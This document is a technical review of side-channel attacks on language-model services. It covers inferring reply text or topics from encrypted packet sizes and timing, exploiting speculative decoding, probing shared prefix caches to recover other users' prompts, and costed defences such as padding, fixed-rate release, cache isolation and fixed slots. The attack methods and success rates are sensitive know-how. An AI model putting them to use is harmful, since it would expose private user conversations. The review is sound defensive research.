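Even when a model does the same work for every token, the number of tokens depends on the text. A language model stops when it picks its end token, so nobody knows the length of a reply in advance. Most services stream the reply, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can therefore see how long a reply is and how fast it grows.

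For a reply of n tokens, the total time is roughly

T ≈ TTFT + (n − 1)·t

where t is the time per token. An observer who has used the same service knows the usual TTFT and t, and can solve for n. Streaming reveals much more, because every packet has its own size and arrival time.

### Token lengths in encrypted traffic

TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, hides the content of a message but adds only a fixed number of bytes to its length. If each packet carries one token, the packet's size reveals the token's length in characters. The sentence "I need more details about your rash." has token lengths of 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1, counting the space before each word.

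In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found this leak in 11 of 16 AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude. Many sentences share the same sequence of token lengths, so they trained a language model on over half a million GPT-4 conversations to translate lengths into likely text. On 10,000 test replies, the model recovered the topic of the opening sentence 54.5% of the time and its exact wording 13.8% of the time. It recovered the topic of the whole reply 38% of the time.

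The test for a correct topic was generous, accepting a reconstruction about alcohol's effect on sleep patterns when the original was about liver function. The attack relies on assistants' stock phrases, since a version trained on ordinary web text recovered the topic of only 5% of opening sentences. On real traffic, the success rate was 38% for ChatGPT in a browser and 17.7% for OpenAI's programming interface (API), which sent tokens in pairs.

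### What the number of tokens reveals

Sending the whole reply at once hides the individual token lengths, but the total time still reveals roughly how many tokens the model produced. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) used this to infer the language a user was translating into. Tokenizers split some languages into more tokens than others, so the number of bytes per token differs between languages, as does the ratio of reply size to request size.

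For Tower, a translation model tested with ten languages, the attack was right 48.0% of the time after one request, 66.3% after ten and 82.5% after fifty. With the client in Ohio and the server in Oregon, estimating the token count from response times worked as well as knowing it exactly. The server handled only one request at a time, which makes timing much easier to interpret.

The number of tokens can also reveal a yes-or-no answer if the model gives longer explanations for one answer than the other. Timing GPT-4o's responses over the internet revealed the answer 74.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the prompts contained examples that exaggerated the model's natural difference in length. With balanced examples, the success rate for another model, Gemma 2 9B, was only 63–67%, even with exact token counts.

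Asking for a 60-word explanation reduced GPT-4o's leak from 88.2% to 61.9% on three especially leaky tasks. It did not reduce Gemma's leak, so a service cannot rely on the model to control the length of its output.

### Topics from packet sizes and timing

An eavesdropper can learn the topic of a conversation without reconstructing any text. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested 28 commercially hosted models. They asked each model whether money laundering is legal, in 100 different wordings, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the sequence of packet sizes and the time gaps between packets.

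Each classifier's score is the area under its precision–recall curve, for which 100% is perfect and guessing gives about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored over 97%. Classifiers that used only timing averaged about 70%, so most of the information came from packet sizes.

A real eavesdropper would be looking for rare conversations. McDonald and Bar Or projected that, if one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic, an attacker could find 5–20% of these conversations with no false alarms for 17 models. This projection is fragile. Their figures imply that each test included about 2,300 unrelated conversations, which is too few to measure such a low rate of false alarms. One false alarm in 2,300 corresponds to about 4.3 in 10,000. An attacker who caught half of the target conversations would then be right only

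0.5 / (0.5 + 4.3) ≈ 10%

of the time. The projected precision for four of the models falls from 100% to 10.5% in just this way. The attack clearly works in a balanced test, but its value for mass surveillance is much less certain.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up generation but makes its pace depend on the text. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is much faster than generating them one by one. The large model accepts the proposed tokens up to the first one it rejects, which it replaces with its own. Text therefore arrives in bursts when it is predictable and more slowly when it is not.

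If the draft model proposes k tokens, the large model can accept any number from 0 to k, so each pass reveals at most log₂(k + 1) bits. For k = 5 this is about 2.6 bits, or up to 258 bits over 100 passes.

In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) found that the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered easy requests twice as fast as hard ones, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 took equally long for both. They could not see which efficiency technique OpenAI used. Using packet sizes and timing from a single reply on ChatGPT's website, they could tell medical questions from programming questions about 80% of the time.

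Claude 3 Opus at first seemed hard to attack because its server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. Carlini and Nasr's attack distinguished two known prompts only 60% of the time. When they used the packet sizes to count the tokens in each packet, the success rate rose to 100%.

An attacker who can add text to a victim's prompt can learn more, even without seeing the reply. In one test, the prompt contained a secret number, and the attacker added a question asking whether it began with a certain digit. The draft model always answered "no", while the large model was right 97% of the time. When the correct answer was "yes", the large model rejected the draft and the second token arrived late, which revealed the digit. With simpler wording, the question revealed the answer only 56% of the time.

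Packet sizes can reveal the same pattern more reliably than timing, because the tokens accepted in one pass often travel together. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tried to identify which of 50 known medical questions a user had sent to a server over 1,500 miles away. They succeeded 77.6% of the time with packet sizes and 14.4% with timing, compared with 2% for guessing. These figures are for a setting that makes replies fairly predictable, and the packet-size figure fell to 24% at a more random setting. Padding every token to the same length would not stop this attack, because the number of tokens per packet would still vary.

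### What providers changed

Cloudflare responded to Weiss and colleagues' attack by adding a string of random length to each streamed token. After McDonald and Bar Or reported their own attack, OpenAI and xAI made changes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft also used random padding. Other providers declined to change anything or never replied.

McDonald and Bar Or retested GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service, and the classifier's score fell from 97.5% without the padding to 92.9% with it. They judged that the attack was probably no longer a practical risk with current techniques, but 92.9% is still far above chance.

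In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a language model and found full defences in only one. OpenAI, for instance, padded the traffic of its web chatbot but not of its API, which put several tokens in each packet instead. Their classifiers used traffic from medical and legal applications to identify the topic with about 90% accuracy. Their full attack, which uses language models to reconstruct conversations, recovered about 70% of the information on average. The attacker needs many example conversations from the same application, and the attack is easier because each application covers a narrow range of subjects.

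### The cost of padding the length

The surest way to hide a reply's length is to make every reply equally long. If a service allows up to 4,096 tokens and replies average 400, always running to the cap takes 4,096 / 400 ≈ 10 times as many steps. Rounding each length up to a power of two takes less than twice as many. This leaves 13 possible lengths, from 1 to 4,096, so the length reveals at most log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits per reply.

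| Rule | Possible lengths | Most that a reply can reveal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 4,096 | 12 bits | 400 |
| Round up to a multiple of 256 | 16 | 4 bits | At most 655 |
| Round up to a power of two | 13 | 3.7 bits | Under 800 |
| Round up to a power of four | 7 | 2.8 bits | Under 1,600 |
| Always run to the cap | 1 | 0 bits | 4,096 |

Rounding the output length up to the next power of two adds about a third to the number of steps if lengths are spread evenly between one power of two and the next. Rounding up to a multiple of 256 also works well on average, but it turns a 10-token answer into a 256-token one.

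Limiting the leak to 3.7 bits does not protect a one-bit secret. Suppose a medical service writes about 120 tokens when a test is negative and 140 when it is positive. The boundary at 128 then separates the two results almost perfectly. A service that knows which answers are sensitive can move its boundaries so that those answers fall into the same group. *Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (2019) treats this as the problem of choosing which running times to merge so that the observer stays as uncertain as possible within a given slowdown. Finding the best fixed grouping is NP-hard in general.

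For translation, *Time Will Tell* estimates the overhead of delaying every reply to take as long as one in the language that needs the most tokens. The overhead is 93% for Tower, whose tokenizer handles Korean inefficiently, and about 13% for two models with more balanced tokenizers.

### Dummy packets and dummy computation

The overhead of padding depends on what the observer can see. If the observer sees only network traffic, the model can stop when the reply is finished and the accelerator can serve someone else, while a gateway keeps sending dummy packets that the user's device discards. With 1,024-byte packets, padding every reply to the length cap would send about 4 MB per reply, and rounding the length up to a power of two would send less than 1 MB on average.

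The machine's operator can see when the model stops, so dummy packets do not hide the length from the operator. Nor do they hide it from another tenant who can observe the accelerator, as in Gu and colleagues' attack on divided GPUs, which recovered exact reply lengths from the duration of decoding. Against these observers, the model has to keep computing:

```
done = 0;
for (i = 1; i <= 4096; i++) {
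    t = next_token();
    done = done | (t == END);
    out[i] = cmov(done, PAD, t);
    if (is_power_of_two(i) && done) break;
}
```

Here `next_token` runs the model for one step. After the end token, the model continues to produce tokens, and the conditional move replaces them with padding. The program branches on `done` only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so an observer learns only the length rounded up to a power of two. The program has to convert the padding tokens into text as well.

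Each dummy step takes about as much work as a real one and uses KV cache memory. The tenfold increase that takes up some bandwidth at a gateway would therefore make the operator's customer pay for ten times as much decoding. Padding to powers of two is thus more realistic than padding to the cap when the operator is the adversary.

In either case, the user can read the reply before the padding ends. But if the user sends a follow-up question during the padding, an observer can infer that the real reply was already complete. To prevent this, the user's device would have to hold the question until the padding ended.

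### Releasing text on a schedule

Padding the number of tokens does not hide how fast they arrive. Carlini and Nasr propose releasing one token at fixed intervals. If no token is ready, the server sends an empty message, and if several are ready, it sends one and holds the rest.

One estimate of the overhead of sending messages at fixed intervals used GPT-4o's speed in several languages. Sending a message every 10 milliseconds caused almost no delay but increased traffic by 50–300%, because many messages were empty. An interval of 80 milliseconds kept the extra traffic below 10% and delayed each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. A faster model would need shorter intervals or several tokens per message.

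Fixed-rate release hides the hits and misses of speculative decoding from anyone watching the network, as long as all messages are the same size. Wei and colleagues found that padding each packet to 1,024 bytes left their attack no better than guessing but made the content 230 times larger. That figure counts only the few bytes of text in each packet. In Claude's traffic, according to Carlini and Nasr, each token came with about 150 bytes of formatting. With that overhead included, the packets would grow only about eightfold.

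Sending the whole reply at once hides the pace of generation and needs no dummy messages. The total size and time remain visible, so the service still has to round both. The user also has to wait for the full reply. At 50 tokens per second, a 400-token reply would appear after 8 seconds instead of starting almost immediately. That delay is reasonable for automated jobs but annoying in a chatbot.

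Wei and colleagues also tested a compromise in which the server collects the tokens from 20 passes before sending them. The attack's accuracy fell from 65% to 9% for one method of speculative decoding. For REST, which drafts tokens from stored text, it fell only from 100% to 52%.

### Why random padding wears off

Random padding is popular because it is cheap and easy to add, but an observer can average it out. Suppose that a server adds between 0 and D bytes to a packet, with every amount equally likely. The padding has a standard deviation of about D/√12. If the observer sees the same packet m times with fresh padding, the error in the average falls to

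D / √(12m)

For D = 48, the error is about 14 bytes after one observation and 1.4 bytes after 100.

Some of this averaging happens within a single reply. Over 400 packets, the padding adds about 9,600 bytes, with a standard deviation of 277. The text is about 1,800 bytes, so an observer who subtracts 9,600 from the total can estimate its length to within roughly 15%. If each packet carries one token, the number of packets also gives the exact number of tokens.

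Wei and colleagues found that padding of up to 48 bytes reduced their attack's accuracy to near guessing for two methods of speculative decoding and from 100% to 27% for REST. Their attack classified each reply separately. An attacker who observed many replies to the same question could do better by averaging them, although this would be harder if the model worded its answer differently each time. Rounding to fixed sizes avoids this weakness because sending the same reply again reveals nothing new.

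### Predictive mitigation

Even with rounded lengths, a leak of 3.7 bits per reply can reveal up to 3,700 bits over 1,000 replies. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) proposed delaying a system's outputs so that their timing reveals no more than a chosen total amount of information, though this slows the system.

The mitigator predicts when each output will be ready and releases it at exactly that time. *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (2015) explains that information leaks only when a prediction fails, after which the mitigator predicts a longer wait.

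For example, a service could send every complete reply 5 seconds after the request. If a reply is not ready in time, the service doubles the delay to 10 seconds for that reply and all later ones. If no reply can take longer than 80 seconds, the delay can double at most four times. An observer learns only which replies caused the doublings. Over m replies, each doubling happens at one of the m replies or never, so there are at most (m + 1)⁴ possible histories and

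leakage ≤ 4·log₂(m + 1)

The bound is about 40 bits for 1,000 replies and about 80 bits for a million. It grows slowly because each failed prediction makes further failures less likely.

The disadvantage is that a single reply that takes a minute makes every later reply take 80 seconds. The service could reset to 5 seconds every day, but each day would then add more leakage. *Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2011) allows predictions to depend on any public information. A language model service could, for instance, keep a separate prediction for each permitted maximum reply length, so that long reports would not delay short answers.

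Predictions also fail for reasons unrelated to the secret. *Deterland* points out that the method can't distinguish harmless variation from harmful variation, so it may slow a system down unnecessarily. On a busy AI server, delays caused by other users would have this effect.

### Prompt length and hidden reasoning

Prompt length can be rounded in the same way, but the user's device has to pad the text before encrypting it. The server then adds dummy tokens, which the attention layers ignore, so that the time to first token depends only on the padded length. Doubling the number of tokens through padding doubles the work in most layers and quadruples the number of token pairs in attention. Unlike padding at the end of a reply, padding the prompt delays the first token.

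Rounding the number of bytes does not fully hide the number of tokens. An English prompt of 2,048 bytes has about 450 tokens, which the server would round up to 512. In a language with half as many bytes per token, a prompt of the same size would have about 900 tokens, which the server would round up to 1,024, so the operator would learn something about the language. To prevent this, the server would have to pad every 2,048-byte prompt to the most tokens it could contain, which may be as many as 2,048. The rounding that Lee and colleagues apply to tokenizer lookups does not cover this later stage.

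Many recent models also write a long chain of hidden reasoning before the visible reply, and the length of this reasoning can help an attacker. *EchoCoT* (2026) uses the number of reasoning tokens to help extract the reasoning, and tests defences that include removing or blurring that number in the API's reports.

It is better to treat the reasoning and the reply as one sequence and pad only the end, because rounding up the reasoning separately would delay the reply. If a model reasons for 9,000 tokens, rounding up to 16,384 adds 7,384 steps before the reply can begin, or about two and a half minutes at 50 tokens per second. Hidden and visible tokens take the same kind of model step, so the operator need not learn where the reasoning stops if the server also converts hidden tokens to text. A gateway can hide the boundary from the network by sending dummy packets during the reasoning. With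 a cap of 65,536 tokens, rounding the total up to a power of two leaves 17 possible lengths, so the length reveals at most 4.1 bits.

AI agents are harder to protect because they make many requests to complete one task. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the encrypted traffic of teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs, analysing contracts and clinical reasoning. A classifier identified the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy, and the traffic of a single agent was enough to detect the kind of task. The researchers hosted the models themselves, so they did not test the defences of commercial providers. Rounding the length of each reply would still leave the number and order of requests visible. To hide those too, an agent would have to send requests on a fixed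 schedule, adding dummy requests when a task needed fewer than the schedule required.

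## Can users share batches and caches without affecting one another's timing?

Even if every request is padded, customers of a busy server can learn about one another because they all wait for the same processor. The observer in this section is another customer, who sees only the timing of their own requests. Giving each customer a separate server would remove the problem but make language models far more expensive to run.

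### Why providers put users in one batch

During decode, a GPU spends most of its time reading weights. An 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights takes up 16 GB, and an H100 reads about 3.35 TB per second, so one pass through the weights takes about 4.8 ms. This limits a single user to about 210 tokens per second. If 64 users share each pass, the GPU produces 64 tokens in little more time, or up to about 13,000 per second. The real gain is smaller because the GPU also has to read each user's KV cache.

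Prefill is limited by arithmetic, so it gains less from a large batch than decoding does. *LLMVisor* (2026), which presents a method for dividing GPU time among customers, notes that batching also makes the GPU time each request uses depend on the other requests, so it is hard to tell which request caused which delay.

### How one user's prompt delays another's reply

In continuous batching, requests join and leave the batch at every step. The serving software limits the number of tokens in each step and normally admits waiting requests in order of arrival. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) timed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an Nvidia L40S GPU with vLLM, a widely used serving program. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, a full step took about 156 ms. The measurements imply that a step takes roughly 20 ms if it only decodes, plus 0.067 ms for each prompt token.

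Suppose that user A is receiving a reply. After 20 ms, user B sends a prompt of 3,000 tokens, and user C sends one of 500 immediately afterwards. With those figures, the server would proceed as follows:

| Start | Work in the step | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | A's next token | 20 ms |
| 20 ms | A's next token, 2,047 tokens of B's prompt | 156 ms |
| 176 ms | A's next token, B's other 953 tokens, C's 500 | 116 ms |
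| 292 ms | One token each for A, B and C | 20 ms |

C waits 272 ms for a first token instead of about 53 ms. A sees two gaps that are longer than the usual 20 ms, by 232 ms in total. If A knows the server's speed, A can work out that other people have just submitted about 3,500 prompt tokens.

Even with a perfectly data-oblivious model, users who share a server can affect one another's timing. Obliviousness makes the duration of a step independent of what the tokens are, but the scheduler still reacts to how many there are and when they arrive. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) found a related effect, in which the gaps between one user's tokens correlated with the whole server's KV cache use. The correlation was above 0.9 at every tested concurrency level of four or more.

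Queueing theory suggests that a better scheduling order would not solve this. In *Mitigating Timing Side Channel in Shared Schedulers*, Kadloor, Kiyavash and Venkitasubramaniam (2013) proved that an attacker who keeps sending tiny jobs to a first-come-first-served queue can reconstruct another user's arrivals without error. In *Quantifying the Information Leakage in Timing Side Channels in Deterministic Work-Conserving Schedulers*, Gong and Kiyavash (2014) studied every deterministic scheduler that never idles while work is waiting. When the victim's traffic is light, even the best of these schedulers only halves a leak that would otherwise be nearly complete.

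### Prefix caching

Prefix caching reveals information about the prompt text itself. Many prompts begin alike, for instance with the same instructions or document. The server keeps the KV cache of earlier prompts and skips prefill for any opening tokens that a new prompt shares with one of them. In vLLM, the cache consists of blocks of 16 tokens, and a block matches only if everything before it matches too.

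A cache hit produces a faster first token, so an attacker can test a guess by sending it and timing the response. Suppose a clinic's prompts begin with a fixed template, followed by a patient's name and then a condition, and there are 500 possible names and 500 possible conditions. An attacker who can confirm the name before guessing the condition needs at most 1,000 guesses instead of 250,000.

InputSnatch (2024), an attack on prompts of this kind, recovered 62% of inputs exactly in a medical setting and between 43% and 100% across types of legal query, according to Abu Bakar's *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse* (2026). Another attack, PromptPeek, uses the order of replies instead of their timing. Some schedulers serve the request with the longest cached prefix first, so if the attacker sends many guesses at once, the reply to the right one comes back early. *Selective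 KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists success rates of 95–99% for PromptPeek, at 148 to 306 requests per token.

In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) repeated three attacks on an undefended server before testing their own defence. The table gives the share of secrets recovered within 10,000 guesses.

| Attack | What it observes | 1.8B model | 8B model | 14B model |
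|---|---|---|---|---|
| EarlyBird | Time to first token | 6.2% | 33.4% | 92.4% |
| InputSnatch | Time to first token | 0.0% | 34.2% | 59.4% |
| OptiLeak | Order of replies | 67.6% | 81.8% | 68.8% |

The two timing attacks work better on larger models because a cache hit saves more time. The set-up favoured the attacker, since the server ran one request at a time and matched prefixes token by token instead of in blocks of 16.

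Other traffic makes the first token's timing much noisier. Abu Bakar measured the timing gap between cache hits and misses on a live server, in units of the timing's usual variation. The gap fell from 0.78 to 0.21 when two simulated users joined, and adding more users made no clear difference. Abu Bakar does not regard this as a defence, and an attacker can wait for a quiet period.

### Separate caches and selective sharing

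The simplest defence is to give each customer a separate cache. vLLM does this by mixing a value called a salt into the cache keys, so that only requests with the same salt can match. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI separates caches by organisation and Anthropic by workspace. Separate caches do not protect people who share an account, such as the customers of a reseller.

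The delay from keeping users' caches separate depends on how much text the users have in common. In three datasets that Chu and colleagues examined, users could reuse 9%, 25% and 63% of the cache from one another. Separate caches lengthened the time to first token by 2.3–8.9% for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and by 8.3–38.9% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

SafeKV, a system by Chu and colleagues, shares only text that appears harmless. Every new cache block starts out private. In the background, simple rules check for sensitive text such as phone numbers, a small language model classifies what the rules cannot settle, and a large model handles the hardest cases. The system also makes a shared block private again if its pattern of reuse looks like an attack. Compared with separate caches, SafeKV raised throughput by up to 2.66 times and cut the added delay before the first token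 by up to 40.58%. Any secret that the classification misses remains exposed.

CacheSolidarity, by Pennas and colleagues, records who created each block and does not consider the meaning of the text. When a second user reuses a block, the system flags it, and from then on other users cannot reuse what follows that block. This allowed up to 70% more cache reuse than separate caches and reduced latency by up to 30%.

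CacheSolidarity does not protect secrets in the first block of a prompt, and it does not stop an attacker's first correct guess, which arrives before there is any flag. Pennas and colleagues estimate that an attacker who has to guess unknown text would be right the first time for 3.24% of prompts with secrets. But an attacker who already has a document and only wants to know whether another customer has submitted it needs just one try. Sun and Xiao tested this case and detected the first reuse almost every time. The flags also leaked information, because their position affects how much of a later prompt the server can reuse.

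### Mirage

Mirage keeps one shared cache and hides the hits by delaying replies. Its designers start from the observation that an attacker has to try many different continuations of the same text, which ordinary users rarely do. The system works in three steps:

1. It counts the new continuations that each user tries after a sensitive prefix. The count fades over time, and repeating an earlier request does not add to it.
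2. The first new continuation passes at full speed. If a second follows soon afterwards, the prefix goes into lockdown.
3. During lockdown, the GPU still uses the cache, but the gateway holds the reply until a cache miss would have produced its first token. It then delays every later token by the same amount.

The gateway has to delay the whole reply because holding back only the first token would release several tokens in a burst. It sets its target time at about the 97th percentile of recent miss times, plus a 20% margin. Yan and Zhang also tried imitating the full range of miss times, which added less delay but left a detectable difference. Lockdown also shuffles the order of simultaneous replies to defeat attacks like OptiLeak.

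With Mirage, none of the three attacks recovered more than 0.4% of the secrets. An ordinary first visit to a sensitive prefix took 150 ms, about the same as without protection, and a request during lockdown took 418 ms. The GPU does no extra work, so under heavy load Mirage handled about 1.6 times as many requests as separate caches. When 64 customers shared one sensitive prefix on a nearly full server, the first token took 611 ms with Mirage, 1,858 ms with separate caches and 542 ms without protection.

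Yan and Zhang prove a bound on what one probe can reveal during lockdown. Let δ be the largest difference between hits and misses in the probability of any set of first-token times. Then no test on the timing of the whole reply can separate hits from misses with an advantage greater than δ, and each probe reveals at most δ bits. If the attacker gets N₁ probes before lockdown, at one bit each, recovering a secret of H bits with negligible error takes at least

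N₁ + (H − N₁) / δ

probes. Yan and Zhang estimate δ at 0.06. A 20-bit secret would then need at least 1 + 19/0.06 ≈ 318 probes.

The proof applies only if Mirage has recognised the prefix as sensitive and put it into lockdown, the gaps between tokens reveal nothing beyond what the first token reveals, and δ is as small as estimated. The last condition is the least certain. The estimate comes from a classifier that scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. A stronger classifier that used the whole reply scored up to 0.63 on the 14-billion-parameter model, which the same conversion would turn into δ = 0.26. Some of the excess over 0.5 may be chance, because the scoring method cannot give a result below 0.5. An automated attacker could also send 318 requests easily, so the failure of the actual attacks is better evidence for Mirage than the bound is.

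The proof covers an observer who is an ordinary customer timing their own requests. It does not cover the operator, hardware side channels, the number of tokens in a reply, or the first probe, which Mirage leaves undelayed by design. A provider can delay the first probe too, but then every ordinary first visit takes about 417 ms. Counting separately for each user has a similar weakness, because an attacker with many verified accounts would apparently get one undelayed guess from each. A single count for all users avoids this, but in one test it delayed 93% of legitimate requests.

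### The saved time reaches the next request

When a cache hit shortens one request, every request queued behind it also starts earlier. Sun and Xiao use this to detect hits. The attacker sends a guess, ignores the reply, and times only a group of short requests sent after it. On an idle server, a hit on 1,024 tokens made all 16 following requests finish 68–69 ms sooner.

Even a hit on a single block can greatly change when other requests finish. Suppose the guess and the next request exactly fill a step of 2,048 tokens if the guess hits. If it misses, the server has 16 more tokens to process, which do not fit, so the next request has to wait for another step. In the experiment, seven of the eight following requests finished about 160 ms later after a miss than after a hit.

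Sun and Xiao measure success by subtracting the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct detections, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. For a 16-token hit, the timing of the guess itself scored 0.07, and the timing of the following requests scored 0.987. Under realistic traffic, on a server at up to half its capacity, the attack still scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. It counts steps instead of measuring total delay, so queueing affects it much less than it affected earlier attacks.

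The attack needs a burst of 20 to 176 requests, ideally uninterrupted by other customers' requests. It worked less well with several servers and larger token limits, and Sun and Xiao did not try it on a commercial service. It reveals only whether somebody has recently sent a given text.

Even perfectly disguising the reply to the guess would not help, because the attacker ignores that reply. Mirage appears to have this weakness, though Sun and Xiao did not test it. The GPU moves on to the next request as soon as it has used the cache, and Mirage's proof covers only the timing of the delayed reply. Random delays added to every reply would need to be far longer than the time the hit saves. Reducing the score to 0.1 took delays averaging 9 to 16 times the shift in timing, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply.

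Sun and Xiao also prove a general limit on how much customers can gain from a shared cache. Customers notice the cache's benefit only through what the service sends back, so any benefit they notice can also reveal information about other customers' text. If the system may leak at most ε about each text, a customer's gain from text that k other accounts have sent is at most proportional to k·ε. With no leakage, customers gain nothing from one another's text, and only the provider benefits.

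The provider can keep that benefit by simulating a scheduler that treats every hit on another customer's text as a miss, and releasing each reply at its simulated time. The provider cannot know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to add a little time to every step that might contain a hit. Sun and Xiao estimate that these additions could cancel out the time saved by one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds, depending on how accurately the provider can predict step times. This scheme hides only the cache's effect on timing, so B's long prompt would still delay A's reply.

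### Fixed slots

To hide the load as well, the server must never let one customer's requests affect another's resources. A strict design would fix four things in advance:

1. **Time.** Steps begin and end on a fixed schedule, and the server releases tokens only at the end of a step.
2. **Batch shape.** Each customer has a set number of token places in every step. The server fills unused places with dummy tokens.
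3. **Memory.** Each customer has a fixed share of KV cache memory, which nobody else can borrow.
4. **Shared text.** Only public text that the provider loads in advance, such as standard instructions, is common to all customers.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each customer would also need separate slots at each expert, so that one customer's tokens could not displace another's.

With 16 customers and 2,048 places per step, each customer gets 128 places. A 3,000-token prompt would take 24 steps, or 3.7 seconds, compared with about 0.24 seconds on an idle shared server. Every step would take 156 ms, so replies would arrive at only about six tokens per second. A repeating pattern of one full step and ten short decode steps would raise the reply speed to about 31 tokens per second, but the same prompt would take 8.5 seconds.

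The throughput lost to fixed slots depends on how often customers are active. Suppose a server has 16 places and customers are active independently of one another. A shared server admits as many customers as it can while keeping the chance that more than 16 are active at once below 1%, whereas a fixed-slot server can admit only 16.

| Share of time each customer is active | Customers on a shared server | Customers with fixed slots | Capacity lost |
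|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 90 | 16 | 82% |
| 25% | 39 | 16 | 59% |
| 50% | 22 | 16 | 27% |
| 80% | 16 | 16 | None |

Fixed slots therefore suit customers with steady work, such as a company that processes documents all day, much better than people who occasionally use a chatbot.

Customers also wait longer. For M customers with equal traffic and a processor that is busy for a fraction λ of the time, Kadloor and colleagues' formulas simplify to average delays, measured in job lengths, of

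1 + λ / (2(1 − λ)) for a shared queue, and 1 + M / (2(1 − λ)) for fixed slots.

With 16 customers and a half-loaded processor, the delays are 1.5 and 17. A language model server runs jobs side by side instead of one at a time, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

As a compromise, the server can change the slots occasionally. Kadloor and colleagues propose dividing them among customers according to each one's traffic in the previous period. An attacker then learns at most how much work other customers sent in each period, not when they sent it. If the server changed the slots once an hour, a single prompt would be hard to notice.

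Nobody appears to have measured a complete fixed-slot language model service. Sun and Xiao tested one part, releasing results at the end of timed steps, in a small benchmark of matrix multiplications. A cache hit left the GPU idle for a period, and the GPU ran faster afterwards, so it missed fewer deadlines. With no safety margin, this difference revealed the hit almost perfectly (a score of 0.98), and a 2% margin reduced the score to 0.55. A 5% margin hid the hit in one experiment, but a repeat with different calibration found leaks at similar margins. These results are a good reason to fill unused places with dummy tokens instead of letting the GPU idle.

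### The same output is not the same timing

Other users can also affect the values a model computes. Computers round after each floating-point addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. GPU software often adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The same prompt can therefore receive a different reply when the server is busy, even if the model always picks the highest-scoring token.

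Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order at every batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes these kernels and reports a test with an 8-billion-parameter model. Generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM and 42 seconds with the batch-invariant version, about 60% longer.

These kernels make the output's values, but not its timing, independent of the batch. In the timeline above, A would receive the same tokens with or without B, but would still see the long gaps. Fixed slots keep the timing constant but don't guarantee the values. A service needs both to hide customers from one another completely. Sun and Xiao's proof for the simulated scheduler assumes batch-invariant output. A constant batch shape should reduce the overhead of batch invariance, because the software no longer needs to change the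 order of its sums as other customers come and go.

Some leaks through values are much larger than rounding differences. Services that store activations as small integers use a scale that depends on the largest and smallest values. If the software computes one scale for the whole batch, a victim's text changes how it rounds the attacker's numbers. *Quantamination* (2026) used this to recover 99.6–100% of a victim's tokens from the probabilities returned with the attacker's output. Computing a separate scale for each token removes this leak, and many services already do so because it is more accurate and efficient.

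## What do confidential AI services protect today, and what are the alternatives?

Several companies run language models inside trusted execution environments (TEEs) so that their own staff cannot read users' prompts. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) serves Apple devices, Meta's Private Processing serves WhatsApp, and Google's Private AI Compute serves Pixel phones. Microsoft rents confidential virtual machines with confidential GPUs, and Anthropic has developed a trusted loader for running models inside such machines. Apple, Meta and Google explain their encryption, attestation and anonymous routing in detail but say much less about side channels.

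### What the chipmakers exclude

These services have the same security limits as the chips they run on. Meta's technical guide *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) notes that AMD excludes side-channel attacks from SEV-SNP's guarantees. The guide's example is Prime+Probe, in which an attacker fills part of the cache and later checks what the victim has pushed out. According to Hornetz and colleagues, whose TDXRay attack recovered prompts from a tokenizer, AMD also excludes attacks by a hypervisor that watches which memory pages a guest uses.

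Intel also excludes this class of attack from what TDX promises to prevent, but it has tried to make some of these attacks harder. An operator who can interrupt a virtual machine after every instruction gets a very precise trace, so TDX detects such interruptions and lets the guest run a random number of instructions instead. Researchers evaded the first detector, which relied on timing, by lowering the processor's clock speed. Intel switched to counting instructions, and other researchers then found a way to exploit the random number generator. This history helps explain the exclusion, since a chipmaker that promised to hide memory accesses would have to defend every shared part of the processor.

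Intel, AMD and Nvidia also exclude physical attacks, and *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) criticises all three for not stating this prominently. The article quotes Anthropic's claim that its enclave "includes protections against physical attacks", and reports that Microsoft's marketing discusses TEE protections without mentioning the exclusion.

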